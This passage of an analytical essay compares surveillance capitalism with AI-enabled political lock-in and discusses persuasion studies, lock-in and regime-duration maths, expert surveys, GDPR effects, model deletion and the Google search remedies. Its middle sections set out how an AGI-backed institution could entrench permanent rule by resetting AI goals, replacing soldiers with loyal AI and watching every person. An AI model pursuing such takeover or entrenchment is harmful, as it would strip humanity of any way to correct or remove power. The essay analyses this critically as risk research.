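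In the longest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats did not make it more engaging, likeable or helpful. Changing its manner had more effect. The researchers adjusted some versions to behave as if they wanted a relationship, with humour, simulated emotion and signs of interest in the person. Compared with people who talked to colder versions, people who talked to these were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, relied on the chatbot 2.7 points more and felt 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information, all on scales of 0 to 100.

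This gives some support to Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), who argue in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* that humanlike chatbots help surveillance capitalism by drawing more out of people. It also means that a company can deepen people's reliance on a chatbot by changing its tone, without keeping a file on anyone. People who discussed personal and emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 points in the fourth. However, the trial did not test whether an attached user would vote or spend money as the chatbot suggested.

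### Ten minutes or ten years

If personal data adds as little as the large 2025 study found, a law requiring companies to delete all their data on users would leave a capable model with roughly 95% of its power to change opinions in a short conversation. Someone could then use AI to win support for a seizure of power without surveillance. Control of the model, including what it will argue for, would matter more. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a developer could use this control to tilt political contests even if every campaign had equal access to its models. Limits on data would still make it harder to choose whom to persuade, which could matter a lot in a close election.

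The experiments so far cannot rule out that years of shared history make an assistant much more persuasive. If so, limits on what it may remember would take away a large part of the power of the company that owns it. Each participant in the four-week trial had at most three and a half hours of conversation. Someone who talks to an assistant for ten minutes a day will spend more than 600 hours with it over ten years, and may also give it their email and calendar. Neither trial tested data of that kind.

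In most of these experiments, researchers also paid people to hold a conversation they would not otherwise have had. Hackenburg and colleagues repeatedly name getting people into such conversations as the main obstacle to persuasion in the real world, where few people want to spend nine minutes debating housing policy with an AI. This is much less of an obstacle for the owner of a popular assistant, because people already use it every day for other reasons.

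It is unclear whether the influence would build up over repeated conversations. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the comparison with debaters, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But an assistant can talk to the same person again. If each conversation moved someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift remained after a month, then with one conversation a month the shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which they may not. In the four-week trial, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging over time, much as Doctorow would expect.

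OpenAI or Google could settle much of this by switching off memory for a random group of users and following them for several years. Outside researchers cannot run that experiment and would learn the result only if the company chose to publish it.

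## Whether either kind of power could become permanent

Someone who has used the same AI assistant for ten years may find it hard to leave, even if it has never changed their mind about anything. Switching costs (the money, time and trouble of moving to another supplier) are one source of market lock-in. Political lock-in would be far worse, because nobody could ever take power away from the people or machines that held it.

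### Switching costs and network effects

Suppose a firm pays an AI developer $10,000 a month, and moving its software to an equally good model would cost $60,000 in rewriting and testing. If the firm plans two years ahead, the developer can charge up to $2,500 a month more than a competitor before switching would save the firm money. This premium can grow as the firm builds more software around the model. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites earlier research on "invest then harvest", in which a company attracts customers with good terms and exploits them once leaving has become expensive. ChatGPT's years without ads would fit that pattern, though the cost of compute explains the ads at least as well.

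A service has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people join. A new social network may have a better app than Facebook, but nobody's friends are on it. Each person gains little by moving alone, so everyone may stay even if most would happily leave together. The same effect can speed up a decline, because each departure makes the service less useful to those who remain. MySpace once seemed unbeatable but lost its lead to Facebook within a few years. Chatbots have weaker network effects, since one person's chatbot works just as well if their friends use another.

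Lock-in can also make a supplier more careless. Burnat and Davidson (not the Davidson who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*) model an AI company that decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds, for instance by threatening to leave. In their worked example, the product would cause harm 60% of the time if the company did nothing. The company reduces this to 27% when switching costs are fairly low, but only to 37% when they are nine times as high, because the customer then barely monitors the product. If independent auditors can also expose the company, the harm disappears. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how outside scrutiny can protect customers who cannot easily leave.

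Enough money can always overcome market lock-in, but no amount would overcome political lock-in. A competitor could offer to pay the firm's $60,000 moving cost, a law could make moving easier, and new customers have nothing to move.

### A government that nobody could replace

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make political lock-in possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument does not require superhuman AI. They worry most about a lock-in of values, in which everyone with power holds values from a narrow set and almost certainly always will. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue one set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

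Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Past rulers could leave only written instructions, which later readers had to interpret. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers how it applies to gene editing. An AGI system could store a detailed understanding of what the institution's founders wanted and apply it to new cases.

Computers can also copy such a system almost perfectly. If each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage, a computer that keeps three copies and takes the majority will get the digit wrong about once in 3,400 tries. With five copies, the error rate falls to about one in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world.

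A dominant institution would then have to carry out its goals competently. Human officials have aims of their own, and AI systems might too, because nobody yet knows how to give a very capable AI system exactly the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem. It could use AI no more capable than people, spend years testing each system, and accept systems whose goals were only close to its own.

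The systems' goals might still drift as the systems learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them, or start fresh copies of the original system to judge difficult decisions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares using these copies to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also suppress any arguments that reliably changed the systems' goals. As a last resort, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

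Finally, the institution would have to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it would mainly need to stop anyone from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. The most extreme form of surveillance they consider would assign an AI system to watch each person constantly. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so by 2032 the annual cost per person might be between $300 and $15,000.

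Finnveden and colleagues also examine what has ended past regimes. The table sets out how AI might remove each cause.

| What ended past regimes | Example | How AI might remove it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | One institution dominates the world, so no foreign power is left | Other powers agree to it or lose to it |
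| Death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and copies replace any that break | Their goals do not drift |
| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or stand aside | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and watch for plots | AI can do every essential job |
| New ideas and technologies | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | The institution controls new technology first, or halts its development | Nobody can develop it elsewhere |

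Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that an institution could preserve its goals and prevent disruption than that it could keep its AI systems faithful. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing.

The case for permanence depends heavily on the assumption of worldwide dominance. A group that seized one country with AI would still face foreign powers, which could overtake it if it halted research to keep its goals stable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival nations might agree on a compromise and build AI systems to enforce it. Forethought describes another route, in which defence becomes much easier than attack and several powers could each keep what they held indefinitely, without a world government.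 A reader's comment on Forethought's post objects that immortal powers with conflicting goals might keep fighting, in which case natural selection would shape the future rather than anyone's original plan.

Hacking is another weakness. In 2022 Finnveden and colleagues were unsure whether a very centralised world would be more vulnerable to it, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. Identical copies of an AI system also share the same flaws, so an attacker who found one flaw might defeat every copy.

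Some kinds of stability would be welcome. An institution could enforce a ban on certain weapons, for example, or guarantee that voters can always remove their government. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection.

### How long is permanent?

A regime is permanent for practical purposes if its chance of ending in any given year is very small, even if it eventually ends. If that chance is k each year, the regime survives t years in a row with probability (1 − k)ᵗ. Adding up these probabilities for every year gives the average number of full years it lasts, (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + (1 − k)³ + … = 1/k − 1, which is almost exactly 1/k when k is small.

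| | k = 1% | k = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| Chance of lasting 1 million years | Practically zero | 37% |
| Even chance of having ended after | 69 years | 693,000 years |
| Average duration | About 100 years | About 1 million years |

Someone born under the first regime could reasonably hope to outlive it, but the second would probably last longer than our species has existed.

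The small yearly chances of a regime falling from separate causes roughly add up. Suppose a regime has a 0.4% chance each year of falling to a revolt, 0.3% to a foreign power, 0.2% to the death of its leader and 0.1% to new ideas. The total is 1%, so it lasts about 100 years on average. If its leader became immortal, the average would rise only to 125 years. Even if new ideas were the only remaining threat, it would last about 1,000 years. To last a million years on average, the regime would have to reduce all four chances almost to zero. This reasoning fits the one estimate that Finnveden and colleagues cite, by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who calculated that an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

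The formula makes the strong assumption that k stays the same every year. New regimes are often fragile, and Finnveden and colleagues expect a ruler to increase stability step by step. A regime with a 10% chance of ending each year for its first ten years, and a one-in-a-million chance each year afterwards, would have a 65% chance of falling within the decade. Yet it would last about 350,000 years on average, because it would hardly ever fall after surviving the first ten.

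The yearly chance of rulers losing power could also rise. If AI squeezed ten years of political and technological change into one, a yearly chance of 1% might become almost 10%. Finnveden and colleagues think such turmoil would give rulers a selfish reason to invest in stability, since they would need it just to stay in power for their own lifetimes.

Nobody knows k for a regime that has never existed. If someone gives a 90% chance that k would be 1% and a 10% chance that it would be one in a million, the average duration is about 100,000 years, almost entirely because of the less likely case. The historical record is too short to resolve this uncertainty. Being 95% confident that k was below one in a million would require records of about three million years of rule by similar regimes without a single collapse. The argument for political lock-in therefore depends on whether AI would remove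 each cause in the table above.

Finnveden and colleagues also point out that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a free society that becomes locked in cannot become free again. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% each year, it would probably happen within 700 years. That calculation assumes the chance stays constant, but people who understood the danger could reduce it.

### A prison with no exit?

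Zuboff argues that people cannot realistically leave surveillance capitalism, and for an individual this is not far from the truth. Someone who deletes their Facebook account still visits websites that broadcast their data to advertisers, and may need an app to bank or see a doctor. But a government can end a system that individuals cannot leave. Zuboff wants governments to abolish surveillance capitalism, which would make no sense if it were already permanent.

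At least four things can still limit this power: laws, courts, competition and users' refusal. Europe's stricter data laws seem to have reduced the trade in personal data, though they have not ended it. In August 2024, a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, almost four years after the government sued. In 2021, Apple began to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. So many people refused that Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. But they could refuse so easily only because Apple, another dominant company, had required apps to ask.

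Companies can weaken all of these corrections. They can lobby against laws, prolong court cases, buy competitors and make refusal inconvenient. They also control much of the evidence that a regulator or court would need. Burnat and Davidson cite their earlier finding that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restrict access to data in ways that prevent independent checks.

But a weakened correction can still end the business. If each of the four corrections had a 1% chance of doing so in any year, the business would last about 25 years on average. If companies halved all four chances, it would last about 50. The business has already survived for about 25 years, but this is weak evidence about its future, because even with an overall 1% chance of ending each year, it would have had a 78% chance of surviving this long.

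Surveillance capitalism also largely fails to meet the three conditions for political lock-in. Nobody is trying to preserve it for its own sake. Shareholders want profits, and if Morozov is right about their motives, they would drop targeted advertising for anything more lucrative. Companies still rely on employees who can resign and speak out, as Hitzig did at OpenAI. Companies also cannot use force to prevent disruption. Google, for example, relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on the police to protect its buildings.

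A company might overcome these limits if governments came to depend on it. Officials who used its AI to run the tax system, write laws and defend the country might not dare to punish it. If voters and judges also relied on its assistants to understand the world, one company could weaken several corrections at once. But its power would then come mostly from doing the state's work, and it could stop selling predictions about people without losing much of that power.

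### The case for one danger, and the case for two

The best argument that the two dangers are one is that even a ruler with an AI workforce might need to watch people. Surveillance capitalist companies have already built much of what this would require, including phones that transmit their owners' locations, software that predicts their behavior, and large archives of what they have said. A government could demand all of this, and Zuboff's fusion scenario describes how corporate and state surveillance have already combined. The same companies could supply the AI workforce. Google runs an enormous advertising business and owns more AI compute than anyone else. In both accounts, powerful people also become less dependent on ordinary people.

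The best argument that these are two separate dangers is that either could disappear and leave the other intact. If every country banned targeted advertising, someone with a sufficiently capable AI workforce could still replace soldiers and officials, copy loyal AI systems and install new cameras. If AI never became good enough to do those jobs, lock-in could not happen the way Finnveden and colleagues describe, but search engines would still sell predictions about their users. Advertisers also need people with money to spend, whereas a ruler with a complete AI workforce would not need people for anything.

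*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if humanity could eventually recover from it, and existential if humanity could not. By these definitions, surveillance capitalism could do enormous harm and still be recoverable, while a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would be existential even if it killed nobody.

Treating the two kinds of power as separate dangers better explains how each works. But the first kind could help produce the second, so treating them as a single danger gives a better warning of how events might unfold. The case for a single danger would be strongest if a recoverable harm could slowly become irreversible without a coup.

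### Slow accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms interact and weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Several of these harms, including manipulation, surveillance and the loss of rights, are usual concerns of AI ethics researchers. If Kasirzadeh is right, treating them as separate from existential risk is a mistake.

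Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, people censor themselves because they are constantly watched, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people trust one another too little to cooperate on repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

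One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without dooming humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the disruption can become irreversible. The scenario also ends in chaos with nobody in charge, so although it connects the ethics camp's concerns to an existential catastrophe, that catastrophe is not a permanent concentration of power.

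"Gradual disempowerment", which Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced as a term in 2025, comes closer. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they argue that AI will increasingly outcompete people at work and in making culture, and that as economies and cultures rely less on people, people will become less able to steer them. *Who's in Charge?* adds an earlier stage, in which people using AI outcompete people working alone. If the AI changes what those people produce, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

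*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, applies the idea to governments. Like Hadshar, it compares a state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil. It says most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly wealthy. They are better evidence that a government can keep people comfortable while giving them little say.

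*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because culture forms the values people use to govern. Distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation, and weak regulation to more AI, which distorts culture further. As proof that this has already begun, the paper says that social media recommendation algorithms have shifted elections. The Facebook experiments offer little support for that claim, though they could not have detected slow changes across a whole society.

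Whether such a process could become permanent depends on how quickly the corrections weaken. Suppose four corrections together have a 4% chance each year of ending a company's dominance. If that yearly chance stays constant, the company has less than a 2% chance of staying dominant for a century. If the company's growing power reduces the yearly chance by a tenth every year (to 3.6%, then 3.2% and so on), it has a 67% chance of staying dominant forever. If the yearly chance falls by only a hundredth every year, the company has less than a 2% chance of staying dominant forever. If the yearly chance stops falling at any level above zero, the company's dominance will eventually end.

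Advertising profits, lobbying and public confusion could make the corrections weaker each year, but would be unlikely to eliminate them while governments, armies and companies still needed people. AI could remove these corrections by replacing those people. By this reasoning, surveillance capitalism might make permanent rule more likely, but could hardly produce it alone.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a few decades, people would have time to restore the corrections. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment becomes permanent only if people hand over decisions and also lose every realistic way to reverse the arrangement, such as the right to overrule the AI or the ability to replace it. A government that let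 AI run its tax office but kept trained staff and a tested backup could still take the work back.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 risks, including "power centralisation". It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

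Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity, at 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, got more votes.

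The 18% covers any outcome at the catastrophic level, including "authoritarian lock-in", a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so it is not the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues also defined power centralisation very broadly, as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups and increasing inequality. Many of the experts' comments were about market power. One described large companies using their control of compute to squeeze out start-ups, and another feared that newly rich AI companies would buy up land and housing.

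In one comment, an expert combined the two accounts, imagining that the three largest AI companies would gain power from a critical mass of data and sell the data to the government for surveillance. Another expert, commenting on the loss of human agency, gave a 10% chance of catastrophe because of gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. These comments show that some experts see a connection, but the study did not measure how common that view is. Its list of risks put surveillance in a different category, alongside disinformation.

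The percentages are also less precise than they look. Only about 80 people rated the severity of power centralisation, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. A forecast for 2030 is also weak evidence about whether power could become permanent.

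The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation fell from 18% to 11%, which left it among the five risks still above 10%. One expert said it was perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Another doubted that small measures would help, and thought that only regulation on an unprecedented scale could reverse the concentration.

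## What limits on data would do

The EU has regulated personal data on a large scale since its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, and researchers have measured the law's effects on companies that track people online. Their results suggest that a privacy law does not automatically weaken the largest of these companies.

### Consent and minimisation

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal reason to collect, share or use personal data. For websites that track visitors, regulators say consent is usually the right one. Visitors have to opt in, and the request has to list each purpose and every company that will process the data. Under the data minimisation rule, a company may collect only the data it needs for a legitimate purpose. National data protection authorities enforce both rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue,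 whichever is higher (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*). Foreign companies that serve people in the EU also have to comply.

Data minimisation depends heavily on who defines the purpose of collecting the data. A company whose purpose is "personalised advertising" can claim to need almost everything. The EU's highest court limited this in 2024, when it ruled that Meta could not use all the data it held for targeted advertising without restrictions on time or type. The US state of Maryland has a stricter wording, under which a company may collect only what is reasonably necessary for the product or service the customer requested. A search company would struggle to justify recording how a person used its search engine merely because advertisers would pay for the information. Maryland's attorney general enforces the law, which has applied to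 companies' use of data since April 2026.

Consent requirements have worked less well in practice than intended. In 2018 most websites that asked for consent offered a choice between "OK" and "More Options", and someone searching for help at three in the morning is likely to click "OK". Many sites started tracking visitors before the visitors had answered. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million, less than a thousandth of its annual revenue. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. *Unlocking Growth*, a more recent review by Decarolis and Firullo, concludes that people have gained clearer rights but only part of the expected benefit, because they tire of consent requests and countries enforce the law differently.

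### How a privacy law helped Google

Websites rely on outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They used a connection that made them look like a French user. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4.

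The market became more concentrated among the vendors that remained, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rising by 17% overall and by 25% in advertising. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Google can gain market share without gaining a customer. In a hypothetical market, ten websites each use Google and four small vendors, so Google has 10 of 50 contracts, or 20%. If each site drops one small vendor to reduce its legal risk, Google still has 10 contracts but the total falls to 40, so its share rises to 25%.

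Peukert and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample. They followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after it. Sites contacted Google's services slightly less often, but Google's share of all contacts still rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. In analytics, which measures what visitors do, Google's share rose by 1.4 points from 39.4%. The concentration index increased by only 1.7%, and when the researchers left Google out, they found no clear change.

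The two studies' results, increases of 17% and 1.7%, are closer than they look. Johnson and colleagues counted Google's advertising and analytics services as separate vendors, so their index started very low, at 146, and rose by 25 points. Peukert and colleagues combined everything a company owned, and their index started at 951 and rose by 16 points. Both rises are small by the standard of US regulators, who start to worry about a merger when it would raise the index by about 100 points. The effect was larger in some parts of the industry, such as audience measurement, where Johnson and colleagues recorded a rise of 239 points.

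Websites had several reasons to keep Google. They share legal responsibility for what their vendors do with personal data, so using a small, unfamiliar vendor is a risk. A large vendor can also spread the cost of lawyers and compliance over far more customers, and may offer a better product. Visitors may be more willing to accept a short list of familiar names. But Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose whether or not a site asked for consent, which suggests that website owners, rather than visitors, caused most of the increase.

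A restriction on sharing data between companies has less effect on a company that collects its own. A small advertising firm has to get data from websites it doesn't own, whereas Google can learn a great deal from its own search engine, video site and phones. The EU has tried to address this with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Since March 2024 it has required them to get consent before combining personal data from their different services.

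It is unclear how long the GDPR's effect lasted. By the end of 2018, websites were using about as many vendors as before, and overall concentration had returned to its old level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The law's effect may have faded, or the years-long growth in vendor use may have hidden it. Neither study had a good comparison group, because even websites that the law did not cover changed their behaviour.

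Both studies also measured the effects of a law that regulators barely enforced. Website operators had to guess what it required, and the safest choice was to drop small vendors. If regulators had strictly applied data minimisation to Google's own collection, Google would have lost data too. The evidence is therefore a reason for governments to design and enforce privacy rules carefully, but it doesn't show that every privacy rule helps the largest company.

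Even the benefits to privacy are hard to measure. Goldberg points out in *Balancing Act* that a website may record fewer visits after a privacy law either because people visit less often, which hurts the site without protecting anyone, or because the site records less about them, which is the law's purpose. Peukert and colleagues did find a lasting fall in tracking cookies set by outside vendors, so the GDPR seems to have reduced at least some data collection.

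### Bans on targeted ads and secret collection

A ban on behavioural advertising would forbid companies from using records of what people have done to choose which ads to show them. No large economy has a complete ban, but the EU has a partial one. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bars online platforms from using sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, to target ads, and from using children's personal data to target ads at them. The European Commission enforces the act against the largest platforms, and national regulators handle most others.

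A ban on behavioural targeting would remove a reason for collecting data, but a platform could still keep the same records and use them to decide which posts keep people watching. A ban might also protect established companies from new ones. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research in which restrictions on cigarette and alcohol advertising made those markets more concentrated, perhaps because newcomers found it harder to become known. That evidence is only loosely relevant, since a new shop could still advertise next to an article about its products if behavioural targeting were banned.

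Zuboff's proposal to outlaw the secret extraction of data would go further because it would apply before anyone chose an ad. Illinois has had a similar rule for biometric data since 2008. Companies need written permission to collect people's fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue without waiting for a regulator. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such lawsuit. In late 2021 it shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited wider concerns about the technology, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason. Still, the case suggests that a narrow rule with large penalties can accomplish more than a broad rule that regulators rarely enforce.

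### Deleting the model as well as the data

A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use can delete the data and keep what the model learned. Regulators have therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the model too. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had built with customers' photos. The EU's data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they could order a company to erase an AI model if it had used personal data unlawfully to develop it.

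Deletion is the only data remedy that could directly take a frontier model away from its developer. Engineers cannot reliably remove one person's information from billions of parameters, so a developer would usually have to retrain the model without the unlawful data, which could cost billions of dollars. The threat might make developers much more careful, but the expense also makes regulators and courts less likely to order deletion.

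A copyright case shows how developers can avoid losing their models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. A company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year can afford such a payment, but losing its best model could be a disaster.

Deletion can also make concentration worse. If two developers are far ahead and a regulator orders one to delete its model, the other may briefly have exclusive access to the most capable AI. And a deletion order doesn't remove copies of open weights that other people have already downloaded.

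### Google's searches: share them or protect them?

Competition law can push in the opposite direction from privacy law, towards more companies holding the same data, as it did after Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling against Google's search monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes how the monopoly sustained itself. Google paid Apple and others up to $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. This brought Google more searches, and the records of those searches helped it improve its results. Better results attracted more users and advertisers, and the advertisers' money helped fund the next default payments.

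Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gets additional searches on Windows computers because it is the default in the Edge browser. The court found that data from these searches had helped Bing become nearly as good as Google on those computers.

The court had to decide how much of Google's advantage to take away. The table shows how it ruled in September 2025 on the government's main requests.

| Request | Decision |
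|---|---|
| Sell the Chrome browser | Refused, because the link between Google's illegal conduct and its dominance was not strong enough to justify a sale |
| Sell the Android phone system if other remedies fail | Refused |
| Stop paying to be the default search engine | Refused because it might hurt the companies Google pays, but the court may reconsider |
| Share data with competitors | Ordered in part: a one-time copy of some of Google's index of the web, and some records of what users search for and do |
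| Supply competitors with search results and text ads | Ordered for five years, with results for at most 40% of a competitor's searches in the first year and fewer later |

Google must also end its exclusive contracts and let the companies it pays change their default every year. It does not have to share its advertising data, according to Fortune (2025). Competitors will pay for what they receive and must meet privacy and security standards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) describes the independent group of experts that will help enforce the order. The remedies last six years.

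Google appealed in January 2026 and wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The federal government cross-appealed only the refusal to ban payments, so it is no longer trying to force a sale of Chrome. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away. Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026) reports that Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data. Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. It is too early to measure whether the order has helped anyone compete. The Knight-Georgetown Institute fears that the court reduced the data sharing so much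 that it may be ineffective.

MediaPost's *Google Barred From Exclusive Distribution, Must Share Data* reported Google's argument that sharing people's searches would endanger their privacy. Google has an interest in making this argument, because it would keep both the records and the monopoly, but the National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling* is right that removing names does not always protect a search history. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches.

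The sleepless woman's search shows why the two aims conflict. If only Google has a record of which result helped her, competitors struggle to build an equally good search engine, but sharing the record with them would expose her search to more companies. Deleting it everywhere would protect her but preserve Google's lead, because Google has already used years of such records to improve its product and a new competitor could not. Regulators can reduce the conflict by limiting sharing to common searches or summaries, but small competitors most need help with rare searches, which are also the easiest to trace to a person.

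The order could also help an AI developer become a larger surveillance business. AI companies can receive Google's data if they plan to compete in search, and Mehta considers them a potential threat to Google's dominance. OpenAI might therefore qualify, even though it already has an advertising business. This would be good for competition, but it would not address Zuboff's objection to surveillance.

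The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to offer competing search engines anonymised data about searches and clicks on fair terms. The European Commission enforces this requirement, which does not depend on a court case.

### Bargaining as a group

Google and AI developers get most of their data from people who have no say over the terms. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should form organisations to negotiate for them. These organisations could ask for money, for reports on how a company uses the data, or for limits on what its AI may do.

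They argue that because copying an article costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to write. AI worsens this by making it easier to extract the value from other people's work. The gains then go to whoever has the capital to use information on a large scale. At the extreme, they argue, this could leave financial and political power with very few organisations, or even one.

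Suppose a thousand newspapers cover mostly the same events, and an AI developer would lose $100 million a year if it had none of their articles. If one newspaper withholds its articles, the developer loses almost nothing, so that newspaper cannot charge much. If all thousand withhold their articles together, they can ask for up to $100,000 a year each. But if 50 of them sell separately, the developer may get most of the news it needs from those 50 and stop negotiating with the rest.

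Competition law may forbid such a coalition, because competitors who agree on a price look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to declare when joint bargaining is legal. Courts could then enforce the contracts like any others. No country has a general system of this kind, but narrower precedents exist. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that limits how studios may use AI. Australia passed a law in 2021 that can force technology companies to bargain with news publishers. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers, but in 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals.

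Meta could walk away because it had little need for news. AI developers may also be able to walk away if they can copy the same facts from elsewhere or train models on other models' answers. Bargaining should work best for data that is new, hard to copy and valuable to the developer, such as a hospital's records or a newspaper's unpublished archive.

### One rule, two companies

Under a strict data minimisation rule, a company could use personal data only to do what the person asked, and would then have to delete it. It could not use the data to choose ads or train models. Two hypothetical companies each earn $10 billion a year, one from an advertising platform and the other from selling a coding model to businesses.

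The platform earns $8 billion from ads it chooses using people's past behaviour, and $2 billion from ads that match the page. Research that Johnson and colleagues cite found that the price of an ad falls by half when the buyer cannot identify the person who will see it. If the platform's behavioural ads lost half their price, its revenue would fall from $10 billion to $6 billion. The loss might be smaller if the limits covered everyone. Advertisers who cannot identify one person can now spend their money on someone else they can identify, but if nobody were identifiable, many would probably keep advertising anyway.

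The platform would also lose non-financial power. It could no longer work out which users support a candidate and remind only them to vote, and it would have no archive of users' private lives to hand to a government. But it would still have its audience and could decide what they saw.

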